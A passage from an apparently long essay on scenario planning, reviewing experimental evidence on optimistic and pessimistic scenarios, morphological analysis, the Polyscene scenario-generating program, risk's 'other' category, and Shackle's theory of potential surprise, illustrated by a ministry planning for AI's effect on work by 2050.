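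In the last two experiments, some people wrote stories and others judged them. Five weeks before the Canadian tax deadline, 98 students each wrote a story about sending in their tax returns. They were told to describe sending them either 28 days early or on the last day, and to make the story either plausible or implausible. Another 98 students each read one of these stories and the instructions its writer had received, then predicted when the writer would finish.

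| Average prediction, in days before the deadline | Plausible good story | Implausible good story | Plausible bad story | Implausible bad story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, about themselves | 19.5 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Readers, about the writers | 24.3 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

A plausible good story made the writers more hopeful than an implausible one did, but the plausibility of a bad story had no clear effect on them. The readers took the bad stories seriously, but gave them too much weight. Among the writers whose finishing dates the researchers could check, readers of bad stories expected them to finish about 6 days early, and they finished about 13 days early. Readers of good stories expected the writers to finish 20 days early, and they finished 11 days early.

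The average of the readers' predictions was 13.2 days early, close to the 12.1 days by which the writers beat the deadline. This is weak evidence for asking outsiders and combining their answers, because the researchers chose the finishing dates in the stories. They set them at 28 days early and exactly on the deadline, and the midpoint happened to be close to the truth. With different dates, the average could have been badly wrong.

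Newby-Clark and colleagues attribute the difference between writers and readers to people's wish to believe they will finish on time. The readers also knew less about the writers' circumstances, which may have made them rely more on the story. But in two earlier experiments that the researchers discuss, unwelcome stories did change forecasts, even though people cared about the outcomes. In one, people imagined Ford or Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election. In the other, graduating students explained why their job search might go well or badly. The researchers suggest that people have less control over an election or an employer than over an essay, and that they ignore a pessimistic story when they think they could overcome the obstacles in it.

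If that is right, the labour ministry will believe some of its pessimistic stories more readily than others. Officials might easily accept that two foreign suppliers could triple their prices, but be much harder to persuade that their own retraining courses will open two years late.

### The pull of the pragmatic scenario

On the raters' optimism scale, the students' realistic accounts fell about four-fifths of the way from the worst cases to the best. The realistic accounts mentioned an average of 0.48 problems each, so most students asked for a realistic story probably described a future in which nothing went wrong. A ministry that asks the people running a programme for a pragmatic account of it may likewise get an optimistic one.

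People may give a pragmatic, or middle, scenario more weight than the others. The article about Pierre Wack warned that managers who receive three scenarios pick the middle one, but the experimental evidence for this is weaker than the warning suggests. According to Goodwin and colleagues, Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with sales graphs. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Perhaps people settled on a favourite scenario, which could easily have been the middle one, and neglected the rest. Goodwin and colleagues left the middle scenario out of their phone experiment because they wanted students to think about the extremes. The students seem to have settled on one story anyway, so removing the middle scenario would not solve the problem.

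A better remedy may be to make the pragmatic writer use records. Newby-Clark and colleagues mention an earlier study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) in which predictions did become less biased when participants had to say when they usually finished similar tasks, then describe how they could come to finish the current one at that time. The study can't show whether the story helped or only the reminder of past performance. This hardly matters for the ministry, because the pragmatic team could do both. It could look up how late the last ten retraining programmes opened, then use the typical delay in its story.

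### Writing a scenario and being handed one

Whether scenarios make people more or less confident may depend on who writes them. Newby-Clark and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and noticed that confidence had fallen when participants wrote their own alternatives and risen when researchers supplied them. Confidence fell, for example, in Schoemaker's 1993 study, in which his MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after developing scenarios, but their forecasts became no more accurate.

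For *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) wrote scenarios and gave 186 people one, two or none to read. They then asked for forecasts over the next fifty years of things like the world's population or Chicago's murder rate. People who read any scenario were more confident than people who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

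These results may conflict less than they appear to. Schoemaker looked at the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence and uncertainty separately and found that the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty. Somebody can be very confident in her forecasting and still give a wide range, for instance because the scenarios made her feel she understands why the range has to be wide.

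Later studies fit the suggested pattern only loosely. Goodwin reports that confidence rose when Önkal, Sayim and Gönül supplied the scenarios in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*. In the phone experiment, supplied scenarios barely changed overconfidence. As the pattern predicts, none of these supplied scenarios made people less confident, but the studies also differed in other ways. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew their topics better than Kuhn and Sniezek's did. To test the suggestion properly, researchers would have to give everyone the same task and randomly assign people to write scenarios or read them.

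People may also fail to use a scenario they wrote themselves, as the students with essays showed. A recent review, *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?* (Goodwin and Wright, 2025), found little evidence that scenarios reduce forecasters' biases. It suggests this may be because the experiments used very short scenarios and the forecasters had no part in writing them. This is a reasonable defence of full-scale scenario planning, but it is mostly untested so far.

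### Better choices without better forecasts

The most encouraging experiments asked people to make a choice. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and great uncertainty. Some used a computer tool built around scenarios, and others a version built around forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* attributes the difference largely to the extra attention this group paid to worst-case futures.

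This seems to contradict the studies of essays and tax returns, in which people ignored the worst case. One explanation is that nobody's pride depended on the fishery. Another is that a worst case can improve a decision without changing what anyone expects. The renter in Leeds may still expect, correctly, to keep her job, but because she has imagined losing it, she keeps half a year's wages in the bank. Researchers who recorded only her prediction would conclude that the scenario had no effect.

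Evidence from experts supports the same conclusion. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied three workshops on American freight transport over the next thirty years. The participants included company executives, planners and academics, whose views would inform public investment. The scenarios were built from driving forces rather than from optimism or pessimism. Each expert spent the morning in one scenario, judging which roads, railways or ports would be useful or wasteful in it, and after lunch the groups presented their conclusions to one another.

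At a workshop for an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements by the end of the day, revising either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Their average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814. At another workshop, 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and keeping it more flexible. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

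The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without any scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts also did not have to answer for their recommendations later. Flexibility is not always an improvement, since a port that badly needs a new crane may lose more by keeping its options open than by buying the wrong model.

The morning sessions also had a less welcome effect, as a few hours spent on one scenario seem to pull people's general views towards it. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable to it 63 per cent of the time. When the group had found it wasteful, they became less favourable 69 per cent of the time. They were judging whether to make the investment at all, although the scenario was only one possible future. Some of the shift may be a wish to be consistent,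 because the experts had helped to decide what counted as useful. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent for the whole group.

### Evidence from companies and governments

Organisations adopted scenarios long before anyone had tested them. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used them. Phadnis and colleagues found only one study that connected scenario planning with company results, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001). Firms that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may have more time and money for planning. In an experiment by Meissner and Wulf (2013), students who used scenarios were less swayed by how someone had framed a problem, and rated their own decisions more highly. The first finding is useful, but the ratings are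 weak evidence that the decisions were better, because the students in the phone study gave high ratings to scenarios that made their forecasts worse.

Better evidence would be hard to collect because companies run scenario exercises in different ways and often keep them secret. The success of a thirty-year investment also depends on much besides the scenario exercise that preceded it. In *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) criticise most of the literature for offering instructions for scenario planning and assertions that it works, but rarely robust evidence.

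*Looking back on looking forward*, a review from the European Environment Agency, found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence government policy because the information is irrelevant, key people do not support the exercise, or the organisation has no place for it in its work. The review also notes that there is little research on the subject. The evidence that best and worst cases improve government policy is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they can distort a student's forecast.

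### From next week's sales to the middle of the century

The experiment in which students forecast phone sales is a poor guide for officials thinking about AI in 2050, because demand in the experiment had no trend. The students should have paid almost no attention to the latest week. Technology does have trends, and they sometimes change, so treating every new AI result as noise would be a worse mistake than the students made by giving the latest week too much weight.

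However, people are probably more tempted to choose the scenario that fits the latest news when they are looking decades ahead. The students could see from twenty weeks of demand that high weeks were often followed by low ones. The ministry has no such record for AI and work. After a month of impressive new systems, a scenario of cheap and reliable software will seem obviously right, and after a widely reported failure, the pessimistic scenario will. Officials will also learn from their mistakes more slowly than a sales forecaster, who gets a result every week.

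People may also neglect pessimistic scenarios about their own plans when they forecast AI, because this neglect depends on having a stake in the outcome and feeling in control of it. A laboratory director predicting how safely her company will develop AI has both. However, the experiments tested individuals with deadlines a few weeks away, and members of a group with different interests might correct one another.

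The two studies with long horizons, Kuhn and Sniezek's fifty-year forecasts and the thirty-year freight plans, are closer to the ministry's problem. They show only changes in confidence and choice. We can't yet know whether the scenarios made anyone more accurate, because the dates in question are still in the future.

None of these experiments included a catastrophic scenario. Their worst cases were a late essay, a slow tax return or a drop in phone sales. People might dismiss a scenario in which hundreds of thousands die even more readily than they dismissed a computer crash, or they might become so frightened that they think about nothing else. The evidence gives little reason to expect one reaction over the other.

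### Safeguards for the ministry

The ministry already has a separate team write each scenario, which should limit the contrast effect as long as each team also fills in its column of numbers before seeing the others. Judging by the freight workshops, a team that spends weeks on the pessimistic future may come to expect it, or at least to favour policies that suit it. Other people should therefore score the policies. If the ministry is too small to find them, each team can score the policies in every scenario except its own.

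Outside readers are most useful for judging stories about the ministry's own performance. Officials from another country could read the account of late retraining courses and estimate how likely such a delay is. Because readers of a single story tend to overreact to it, some should read the optimistic account and others the pessimistic one, and all should see how long earlier programmes took. If the two groups' estimates still differ widely, the stories are influencing them more than the record is.

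The ministry should also record its officials' predictions before anyone reads a scenario, and again afterwards. Suppose twenty officials predict, on average, that 72 per cent of adults will be in paid work in 2050. Ten of them read the pessimistic scenario, and their average falls to 64. The other ten read nothing, but after another week to think, their average falls to 70. Reading the scenario then accounts for about 6 points of the 8-point fall, though the figure is rough because the groups are so small.

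The ministry still has to decide whether the officials were right to change their minds. It can ask each of them what they learned from the story. An official who had never considered that two suppliers might buy up their rivals has a good reason to lower her estimate. One who had already considered this, and changed her estimate only because the unemployed school-leavers were hard to forget, should probably go back to her first answer.

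## How many scenarios are enough?

One official considered that two suppliers might buy up their rivals only because a team had written a scenario about it. The more scenarios the ministry has, the fewer such possibilities it will overlook. But officials also have to read the scenarios, remember them and score every policy in each one. With three policies, that means 12 scores for four scenarios and 300 for a hundred, and nobody will remember how a hundred scenarios differ.

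### Two, three, four or more

Most practical advice is to use between two and six scenarios. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, by a consultant who had built scenarios for 25 years, recommends at least four. It claims that people who see three always pick the middle one, while four force them to discover which way they lean. It considers two enough only if one large uncertainty dominates.

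Shell's planners tried sets of two, three and four scenarios. Business901, a marketing blog, quotes their conclusions from Gill Ringland's book *Scenario Planning* (1998). They concluded that four scenarios encouraged people to think in different directions and helped to create a vision, while three led people to expect that one was "the forecast". With two, the planners could make the stories very distinct without making one good and the other bad.

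Other sources give similar numbers. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) write in *Polyscene* that workshops usually produce three to five scenarios, citing a 2013 review by Muhammad Amer, Tugrul Daim and Antonie Jetter. The consultants Coates and Jarratt, whose technique is described in *The Current State of Scenario Development*, worked with four to six themes.

The advice from McKinsey and Shell is based on experience. Neither account compares similar groups working with different numbers of scenarios, so they offer no evidence against using five scenarios instead of four. Adding a fourth scenario may not stop people from picking the middle. McKinsey also reports that managers tend to choose the one or two scenarios closest to the present and dismiss the extremes as a waste of time. With four scenarios, managers could still dismiss the extremes and choose from the two in the middle.

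How the scenarios differ probably matters more than how many there are. Two stories with different causes can teach a group more than four that run from very good to very bad, an arrangement McKinsey advises against. The article also describes a test of breadth, in which the group lists extreme events from the past thirty or forty years and checks whether its set contains anything comparable. The consultant learned the need for breadth from his own team's mistake. When oil cost $120 a barrel, the team presented a scenario with oil at $70, and someone asked what would happen at $10. The team called that unnecessarily radical, but the price soon fell below $50.

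### Counting the combinations

Morphological analysis starts from the other aim, which is to cover every possibility. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used it for a set of scenarios about advanced AI. People using the method list the driving forces, give each a few possible values, and treat every combination as a candidate scenario. The ministry's list might look like this.

| Driving force | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
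|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's paid work that software can do | A fifth | Half | Nearly all |
| Number of firms selling it | Many | Two | One |
| Price of the software | Low | Middling | High |
| How it fails | Rarely, with little harm | Often, with little harm | Rarely, with vast harm |
| What customers want | Software | Whichever is cheaper | A human being |

Five driving forces with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. That is too many to discuss one by one, so the group checks pairs of values instead. Five forces form ten pairs, and each pair of forces has nine pairs of values, which makes 90 checks. The difference grows with the number of forces. Ten forces with three values each give 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values.

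Suppose the ministry decides that many sellers can't coexist with a high price, because they would undercut one another. The other three forces can take 27 combinations of values, so ruling out this pair removes 27 futures. The ministry then rules out software that does nearly all of today's work but often makes mistakes, because people would have plenty of work correcting them. That pair also occurs in 27 combinations, but three of those contain the first pair and have already been removed, so ruling it out removes 24 more and leaves 192.

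Crossing out pairs shortens the list quickly, but a single wrong judgement removes 27 futures from consideration. An economist in the early 1960s might well have crossed out high inflation together with high unemployment, and many countries had both in the 1970s. Checking pairs can also leave impossible futures on the list. If a country can afford any two of three programmes but not all three, a future with all three stays on the list because every pair in it looks consistent.

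A related method, cross-impact balances, replaces yes-or-no judgements with scores for how much one development influences another, and keeps the combinations whose scores are consistent. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that both methods produce only an end state. Someone still has to work out whether and how the world could get there.

### Four moods, few causes

Two values in the list of driving forces, software that does nearly all of today's work and customers who want a human being, never appeared in the ministry's original four scenarios. The matrix and Dator's archetypes later supplied them. The teams had followed their instructions, but an instruction to be optimistic or pessimistic doesn't specify which causes to use.

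Another ministry could follow the same four instructions and write four scenarios that all have a single cause, the price of software. The price falls in the optimistic scenario, fluctuates in the pragmatic one, triples for a decade in the pessimistic one, and in the catastrophic one rises so far that hospitals can't run their equipment and thousands of patients die.

Each scenario contains ten pairs of values, so even four well-chosen scenarios can include at most 40 of the 90 pairs. A group would need at least nine scenarios to include every pair. The catastrophic story is limited in the same way, because the ministry's engineers thought of five ways to lose the power grid and it describes only one.

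The framings are still useful, because a group can write its four stories first and then mark on the list which values they use. The ministry would find "nearly all" and "a human being" unmarked and could add a scenario for each.

### Choosing a few that differ

The ministry still has 192 combinations and wants about five. McKinsey suggests drawing a two-by-two matrix for every pair of important uncertainties. Five uncertainties give ten matrices with 40 corners in total, but drawing them usually shows that some uncertainties move together and can be merged. According to the article, a group can usually reduce the possibilities to four or five major futures.

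Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which a program finds thousands of plans and a person wants a handful that differ substantially. Abdelwahed and colleagues review the methods. Srivastava and colleagues (2007) changed existing planning programs so that any two plans they return differ by more than a set amount. Katz and Sohrabi (2020) generated a large collection of plans, then selected from it by grouping similar plans or adding plans one at a time. Katz and others later calculated the most varied set exactly. Abdelwahed's own planner, which predates the review, finds one plan, excludes any others that behave like it, and searches again.

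The ministry could borrow the idea by counting the driving forces on which two futures differ. At most three futures can all differ on all five forces, because each force has only three values and a fourth future would have to reuse one. If the ministry lets any two futures share a value on one force, it can have up to six. The number of futures therefore limits how different they can all be.

The weakness of counting differences is that it treats them all as equally important. Two futures might differ in all five forces and still leave the same number of people in work, with each policy working as well in one as in the other. It makes more sense to choose scenarios whose outcomes differ in ways that matter to the decision.

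### A program that writes scenarios

Abdelwahed and colleagues took this approach in their program, Polyscene. An analyst gives it a list of actors, what each wants, the events that can happen, and what each event requires and changes. The analyst also chooses which facts distinguish one ending from another and sets a maximum number of events. The program finds every different ending it can reach within that limit and returns one story for each.

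Their simplified model of the 1973 oil crisis is small enough to follow by hand. It has five possible events:

- War breaks out between Egypt and Israel.
- The United States resupplies Israel, which requires a war.
- The oil producers' cartel imposes an embargo, which requires a resupply and a united cartel.
- The cartel splits.
- The American economy grows, which in this model requires a split cartel.

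There are 14 possible stories with at most three events, including one in which nothing happens. Polyscene rejects ten because they include a war or a split that no later action depends on. It rejects two more because America's ability to buy oil is the same at the end as at the start. In one of the two remaining stories, war is followed by resupply and then an embargo. In the other, a split is followed by growth.

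The rules that keep the set short also remove some useful stories. In one rejected story, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and no embargo follows. An oil company might still want to read it, if only to avoid assuming that every war will cut off its supplies.

### Six countries and four shipping routes

For a larger example, the researchers chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 (2^15) possible combinations. The program started from the countries' relations on 1 January 2021, taken largely from news data for the preceding week, and could use 65 types of event. With at most five events, it returned eight outcomes in about eight seconds.

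| At war when the scenario ends | Fought by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Yes |
| Iran and the United States | Yes |
| Iran and Ukraine | No |
| Russia and the United States | No |
| Russia and Ukraine | Yes |
| Iran with Israel and the United States | Both |
| Iran with Ukraine and the United States | Only Iran and the United States |
| The United States with Iran and Russia | Only Iran and the United States |

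Five pairs go to war in at least one scenario, and three of them did fight. The other ten pairs stayed at peace in every scenario and in reality. Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three pairs that fought about 2 per cent of the time.

However, random picking is easy to beat. The model began with seven pairs already tense or hostile, and all three wars came from those seven. Picking five of the seven at random would include all three about 29 per cent of the time, so much of the model's success came from its starting data. Abdelwahed and colleagues also counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war when they checked the results, although their starting data counted a pair as at war only if news reports recorded each side using force at least 280 times in a week.

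The scenarios' storylines were less accurate than their outcomes. In the Russian scenario, Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. In the scenario with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, whereas in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran replied by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. A planner who took signposts from these storylines would have watched for the wrong events. All three wars were under way from 22 to 24 June 2025, but no outcome in the set contains three wars, even when the researchers allowed seven events.

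Their second example is about how trouble on a shipping route would affect a company waiting for supplies, such as a manufacturer waiting for parts. Polyscene returned three outcomes for each of four routes.

| Route | What the set included | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | The blockage of March 2021, and the diversion of container ships from December 2023 | The factory stoppages of January 2024. Its story also gives a blockage as the cause of the diversion, when the real cause was attacks on ships. |
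| Port of Baltimore | The closure and diversions after a ship hit a bridge in March 2024 | It added a surge in demand and other events that no source records. |
| Panama Canal | A diversion, as happened to one shipping service in 2024 | It sent the ships round the Strait of Magellan, but Maersk moved the cargo by rail, which the model lacks. |
| Strait of Hormuz | Nothing that happened in the period | None of its three outcomes occurred. |

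The researchers don't count the 2021 blockage as a success, because they had used it to set the model's thresholds. The model's most serious failure is the missing stoppages, since a manufacturer would care about them most. Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants when deliveries were late. In the model, a factory stops only after six events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock.

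All of this tests the program on events its makers knew about. They took precautions, such as using pre-2021 news for the starting positions and drawing the shipping events from older literature. But they still chose the countries, the events and the thresholds, and five of their six countries fought in at least one of the three wars. A team choosing in January 2021 might have picked Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had just fought a war, and left out Ukraine. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. To test the program properly, they could publish a set of scenarios for the next five years, ask well-informed people to list the wars they think possible, and see which does better.

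### The scenarios nobody has thought of

Polyscene includes every permitted ending that its listed events can reach in five steps, and the ministry's 243 combinations are complete in the same way. But neither can cover possibilities that people left out of the model, such as a railway or a sixth driving force. Different methods can also produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem, as Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) note in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*. A set of scenarios can therefore exhaust a stated list of factors, values and events without covering everything that might happen in the world.

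Engineers met this difficulty when they assessed nuclear power. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis published in 1975, argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so any finished analysis must be incomplete. They worried more about accidents nobody had thought of than about those on the list. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, agreed that the analysis must be incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too.

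They defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would do. To complete the list, they added a category called "other" for everything not included elsewhere. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but it requires an analyst to give the category a probability, like the rest, and defend the number with evidence. One piece of evidence always available is that no accident in the "other" category has happened yet, because the analysts would have listed any that had.

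Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much that is worth. Suppose the ministry's engineers think it equally likely that unlisted kinds of failure have a 10 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, which averages 5.5 per cent. Then they note that thirty years have passed without one. The chance of that is about 4 per cent if the higher rate is right and 74 per cent if the lower one is. The engineers should now be about 95 per cent sure of the lower rate, and their estimate for next year falls to about 1.5 per cent. The chance of at least one such failure in the 24 years to 2050 is still roughly one in four.

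The clean record of the "other" category is misleading, because analysts add each new kind of accident to the list once it has happened, which leaves the category empty however many surprises there have been. The ministry would do better to check the lists that were in use when past failures occurred. Suppose the country had eight major failures in thirty years, and the official risk lists of the time omitted two of them. Unlisted failures then occurred about once every fifteen years, a rate of almost 7 per cent a year. The engineers' calculation would count neither of the two, because both are on today's list.

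Kaplan and Garrick also explain how to estimate the frequency of unlisted accidents, but not how much damage they would do, which may matter more for a catastrophe. Thirty quiet years are also weak evidence about a power grid that will run on software nobody has used before. The "other" category is still worth having because it reserves some probability for futures outside the set. The ministry's four scenarios left none for them, since their chances added up to 100 per cent. The category also gives officials a reason to keep some money and trained staff uncommitted to any particular plan.

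### When to stop

Most groups stop when they run out of money or time. That is fine as long as they don't assume they have covered the possibilities. Polyscene's limit of five events is similarly practical. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose five because it was the smallest number that allowed a scenario with two wars. That doesn't show how many events it takes to reach the futures that matter.

Another rule is to stop when new scenarios only repeat old ones. The results from Polyscene show how this can go wrong.

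| Most events allowed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for the six countries | 5 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Outcomes for the Suez Canal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The Suez results look complete, so a planner who raised the limit three times and got the same three outcomes each time would reasonably stop. That planner would still have no scenario in which the factories close. A workshop can also seem finished when the participants have only run out of ideas. Before stopping, the organisers should bring in a few outsiders and see whether they come up with the same futures.

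The best rule for a ministry making a decision is to stop adding scenarios when new ones no longer change the decision. In the original table, adoption with oversight had the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the ministry now adds three scenarios and its panel gives the scores below. The scores are invented, and each policy's regret is in brackets.

| New scenario | Fast adoption | Adoption with oversight | Restriction |
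|---|---|---|---|
| Software is cheap and reliable, and hardly anyone has a job | 45 (15) | 50 (10) | 60 (0) |
| A flood destroys the grid's spare transformers | 20 (25) | 40 (5) | 45 (0) |
| Foreign spies recruit government inspectors and use their access to shut down essential services | 55 (0) | 0 (55) | 50 (5) |

The first two scenarios leave oversight as the recommended policy, since its largest regret is still 15, against 40 for fast adoption and 60 for restriction. A ministry whose rule was to stop after two scenarios without a change would stop there, before considering the story about the spies. That story raises oversight's largest regret to 55, and fast adoption becomes the recommended policy.

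Once the ministry has a favourite policy, it should therefore ask someone to write the scenario in which that policy does worst. This may lead the ministry to improve the policy instead of replacing it. For example, if letting inspectors read the systems' records but not control the systems raises oversight's score in the spy scenario from 0 to 45, its regret there falls to 10 and oversight is the best choice again. But someone can always invent a stranger way for the policy to fail, so the panel also has to decide which scenarios belong in the table.

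## How a plausible future differs from a possible one

Someone on the ministry's panel might object to the story about foreign spies by saying that an inspector's account can't shut down a power station, that he can't imagine spies recruiting an inspector, or that such a plot could work but is very unlikely. An engineer can check the first objection by trying it. The second depends partly on the panellist, since a colleague who once worked in counter-intelligence may find the recruitment easy to believe. The third requires an estimate of the plot's probability. If the panel treats all three as a complaint that the story is "unrealistic", it may reject a scenario for a reason nobody has examined.

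### From logic to likelihood

These examples from flight show several levels at which a future can fail. Each example meets the condition in its own row but fails the one in the row below.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Is the description free of contradiction? | A spacecraft travels faster than light. |
| Physically possible | Do the laws of nature allow it? | A spacecraft carries living people to another star by 2050. |
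| Practically feasible | Could people do it with the skills, money and time they have? | Airships replace every jet between London and New York by 2050. |
| Plausible | Can the people judging it see how it could come about? | Supersonic airliners carry most passengers between London and New York in 2050. |
| Probable | Does it have a substantial numerical chance? | Ordinary jets still carry most of those passengers in 2035. |

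Whether something is possible depends on the world rather than on what people believe. Newton Baker thought it absurd that bombs could sink a battleship, but Billy Mitchell's aircraft sank one in 1921. Feasibility also depends on the world, but it changes over time. Although the laws of nature allowed powered flight in 1800, nobody could build a light enough engine until about a century later.

Plausibility is a judgement, so it depends on who makes it and what they know. An investor who has never studied physics may find a perpetual-motion machine plausible, although no one can build one. Some futures that people find plausible therefore can't happen, so plausible futures are not just the more believable subset of possible ones.

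Estimates of probability also depend on what people know. But if an official gives many events a 70 per cent chance, her colleagues can later check whether about 70 per cent of them happened. They can't check her judgment this way if she only calls the events plausible, because the word doesn't commit her to a number.

### What people judge when they call a future plausible

Van der Helm (2006) complained in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* that futures researchers often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably. He argued that language is their main tool, and that distinguishing between the three terms would help them better understand the purpose of their work.

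Plausible futures are hard to distinguish from merely possible ones because people seem to judge plausibility by comparison with the past. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a study in which participants in scenario exercises compared each story with "what has gone on before". They also quote a definition of a plausible scenario as one that fits what people know has happened in the past. Many planners prefer plausibility to probability because they think probability ties them to past events. If plausibility also ties them to past events, they gain little by using it instead.

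Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, reviewed how risk analysts use "plausibility" and concluded that it combines how likely an outcome is with how good the knowledge behind that judgement is. They recommend stating the two separately, as a range of probabilities and a rating of the knowledge.

Calling a future "plausible" can hide how uncertain its probability is and how much further research could change a decision. Suppose the ministry's engineers call two ways of losing the power grid "fairly plausible". One is a flood, which they give a 4 to 6 per cent chance based on a century of river records. The other is a faulty update to untried software, which they give a 1 to 30 per cent chance. More river records would hardly change what the ministry does about floods. Research into the software could change its plans a great deal,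 because the ministry may want a different policy if the chance is 1 per cent than if it is 30 per cent.

Their proposed definition of "plausible" seems the most useful, though it loses much of what planners liked about the word. A planner who follows it has to write down numbers, even if only as a range.

### Shackle's scale of surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring uncertainty by surprise instead of probability. The decision-maker asks how surprised she would be if an outcome happened while she still saw the world as she does now. She might answer on a scale from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to 10, for one that seems impossible (Derbyshire, 2026, *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*).

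On Shackle's scale of surprise, several rival outcomes can all score 0. An official who thinks the price of software could easily fall, stay the same or rise would give all three a 0, because none of them would surprise her. If she used probabilities instead, they would have to add up to 100 per cent, so she might give each outcome a third. Suppose a colleague then suggests that the government could make the software free. To give that outcome any probability, she has to take some from the other three, whereas on Shackle's scale she can give it a 2 and leave the others at 0.

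She can give an outcome a low score without expecting it. Shackle measured belief with two numbers, her surprise if an outcome happens and her surprise if it doesn't. The second number equals the lowest score of any rival outcome. In the example, a rise in price scores 0, but so does the absence of a rise, because a fall wouldn't surprise her either. If anything except a rise would astonish her, and she gives every rival at least a 9, then the absence of a rise also scores at least 9, and she firmly believes that prices will rise. A probability of one third would be the same whether she had studied the market and found the three outcomes equally likely or knew nothing about it.

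Shackle thought this made his scale better at handling futures that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick put such futures in a category called "other" and gave it a probability. Shackle used a similar category, but called it an "insidious fallacy" to think this solves the problem if the analyst keeps using probabilities. Suppose the ministry reserves 5 per cent for "other", and a year later its engineers discover two new dangers with a 4 per cent chance each. The reserve is too small to cover both, so the ministry has to lower the probabilities of its existing scenarios. Derbyshire worries that officials will then neglect one of those scenarios even though it is as dangerous as before.

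People are also likely to make the reserve too small. Derbyshire gives the example of someone estimating her chance of being late tomorrow. Her estimate tends to be lower than the total she would reach by separately estimating the chances of oversleeping, getting stuck in traffic and meeting a friend on the way.

However, the feature that lets Shackle's scale accommodate new outcomes also discards information. By his rules, an event is only as surprising as the least surprising route to it. If the ministry's engineers score each of their five routes to a power cut at 4, losing the grid also scores 4, and it would still score 4 if they found twenty more such routes. With probabilities, each route had only a 5 per cent chance, but the five together gave a 25 per cent chance of losing the grid. A ministry that used only the surprise scale would miss its engineers' main finding, that the combined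 risk is much higher than the risk from any single route.

### A theory of best and worst cases

Shackle's theory also includes a method for choosing between options. For each option, the decision-maker finds the gain and the loss that most hold her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. Derbyshire describes an entrepreneur who considers investing $5,000. The loss that most holds his attention is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and the gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. He finds a similar pair for every other investment, then chooses the investment whose pair he likes best.

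Shackle's theory is about as close as economics comes to a defence of writing one optimistic scenario and one pessimistic one. Shackle himself connected his ideas with Shell's scenarios, which were not built from attitudes such as optimism and pessimism. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire reports that Shackle wrote to Michael Jefferson, Shell's chief economist, of an "essential unity" between the two. Shell had refused to attach probabilities to its scenarios because doing so made people lose interest in examining unlikely futures, including some that could do great damage.

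Comparing only two outcomes for each option leaves out everything between them. Suppose two retraining schemes could each find work for anywhere between 1,000 and 9,000 people, but schemes like the first have usually found work for 7,000 and schemes like the second for 2,000. If the extremes are equally surprising for both schemes, Shackle's rule can't distinguish between them. He could reply that he meant the theory for decisions nobody can repeat, because making them changes the conditions in which they were made. That reply fits handing the power grid to new software, which has no track record, better than it fits retraining schemes, which have one.

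Economists at first praised his theory highly, but according to Earl and Littleboy (2014), interest had almost disappeared by 1961. The rival approach, which gives every outcome a subjective probability, became standard. Some researchers have continued to look for alternatives. For example, *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) examines how a mathematical theory of possibility could help people analyse the distant future.

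### Asking for surprising values

Planners could borrow the word "surprising" from Shackle without adopting his whole theory. In intuitive logics, a group identifies the two most extreme plausible outcomes for each cluster of driving forces. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether replacing "plausible" with "surprising" would produce a wider range of outcomes.

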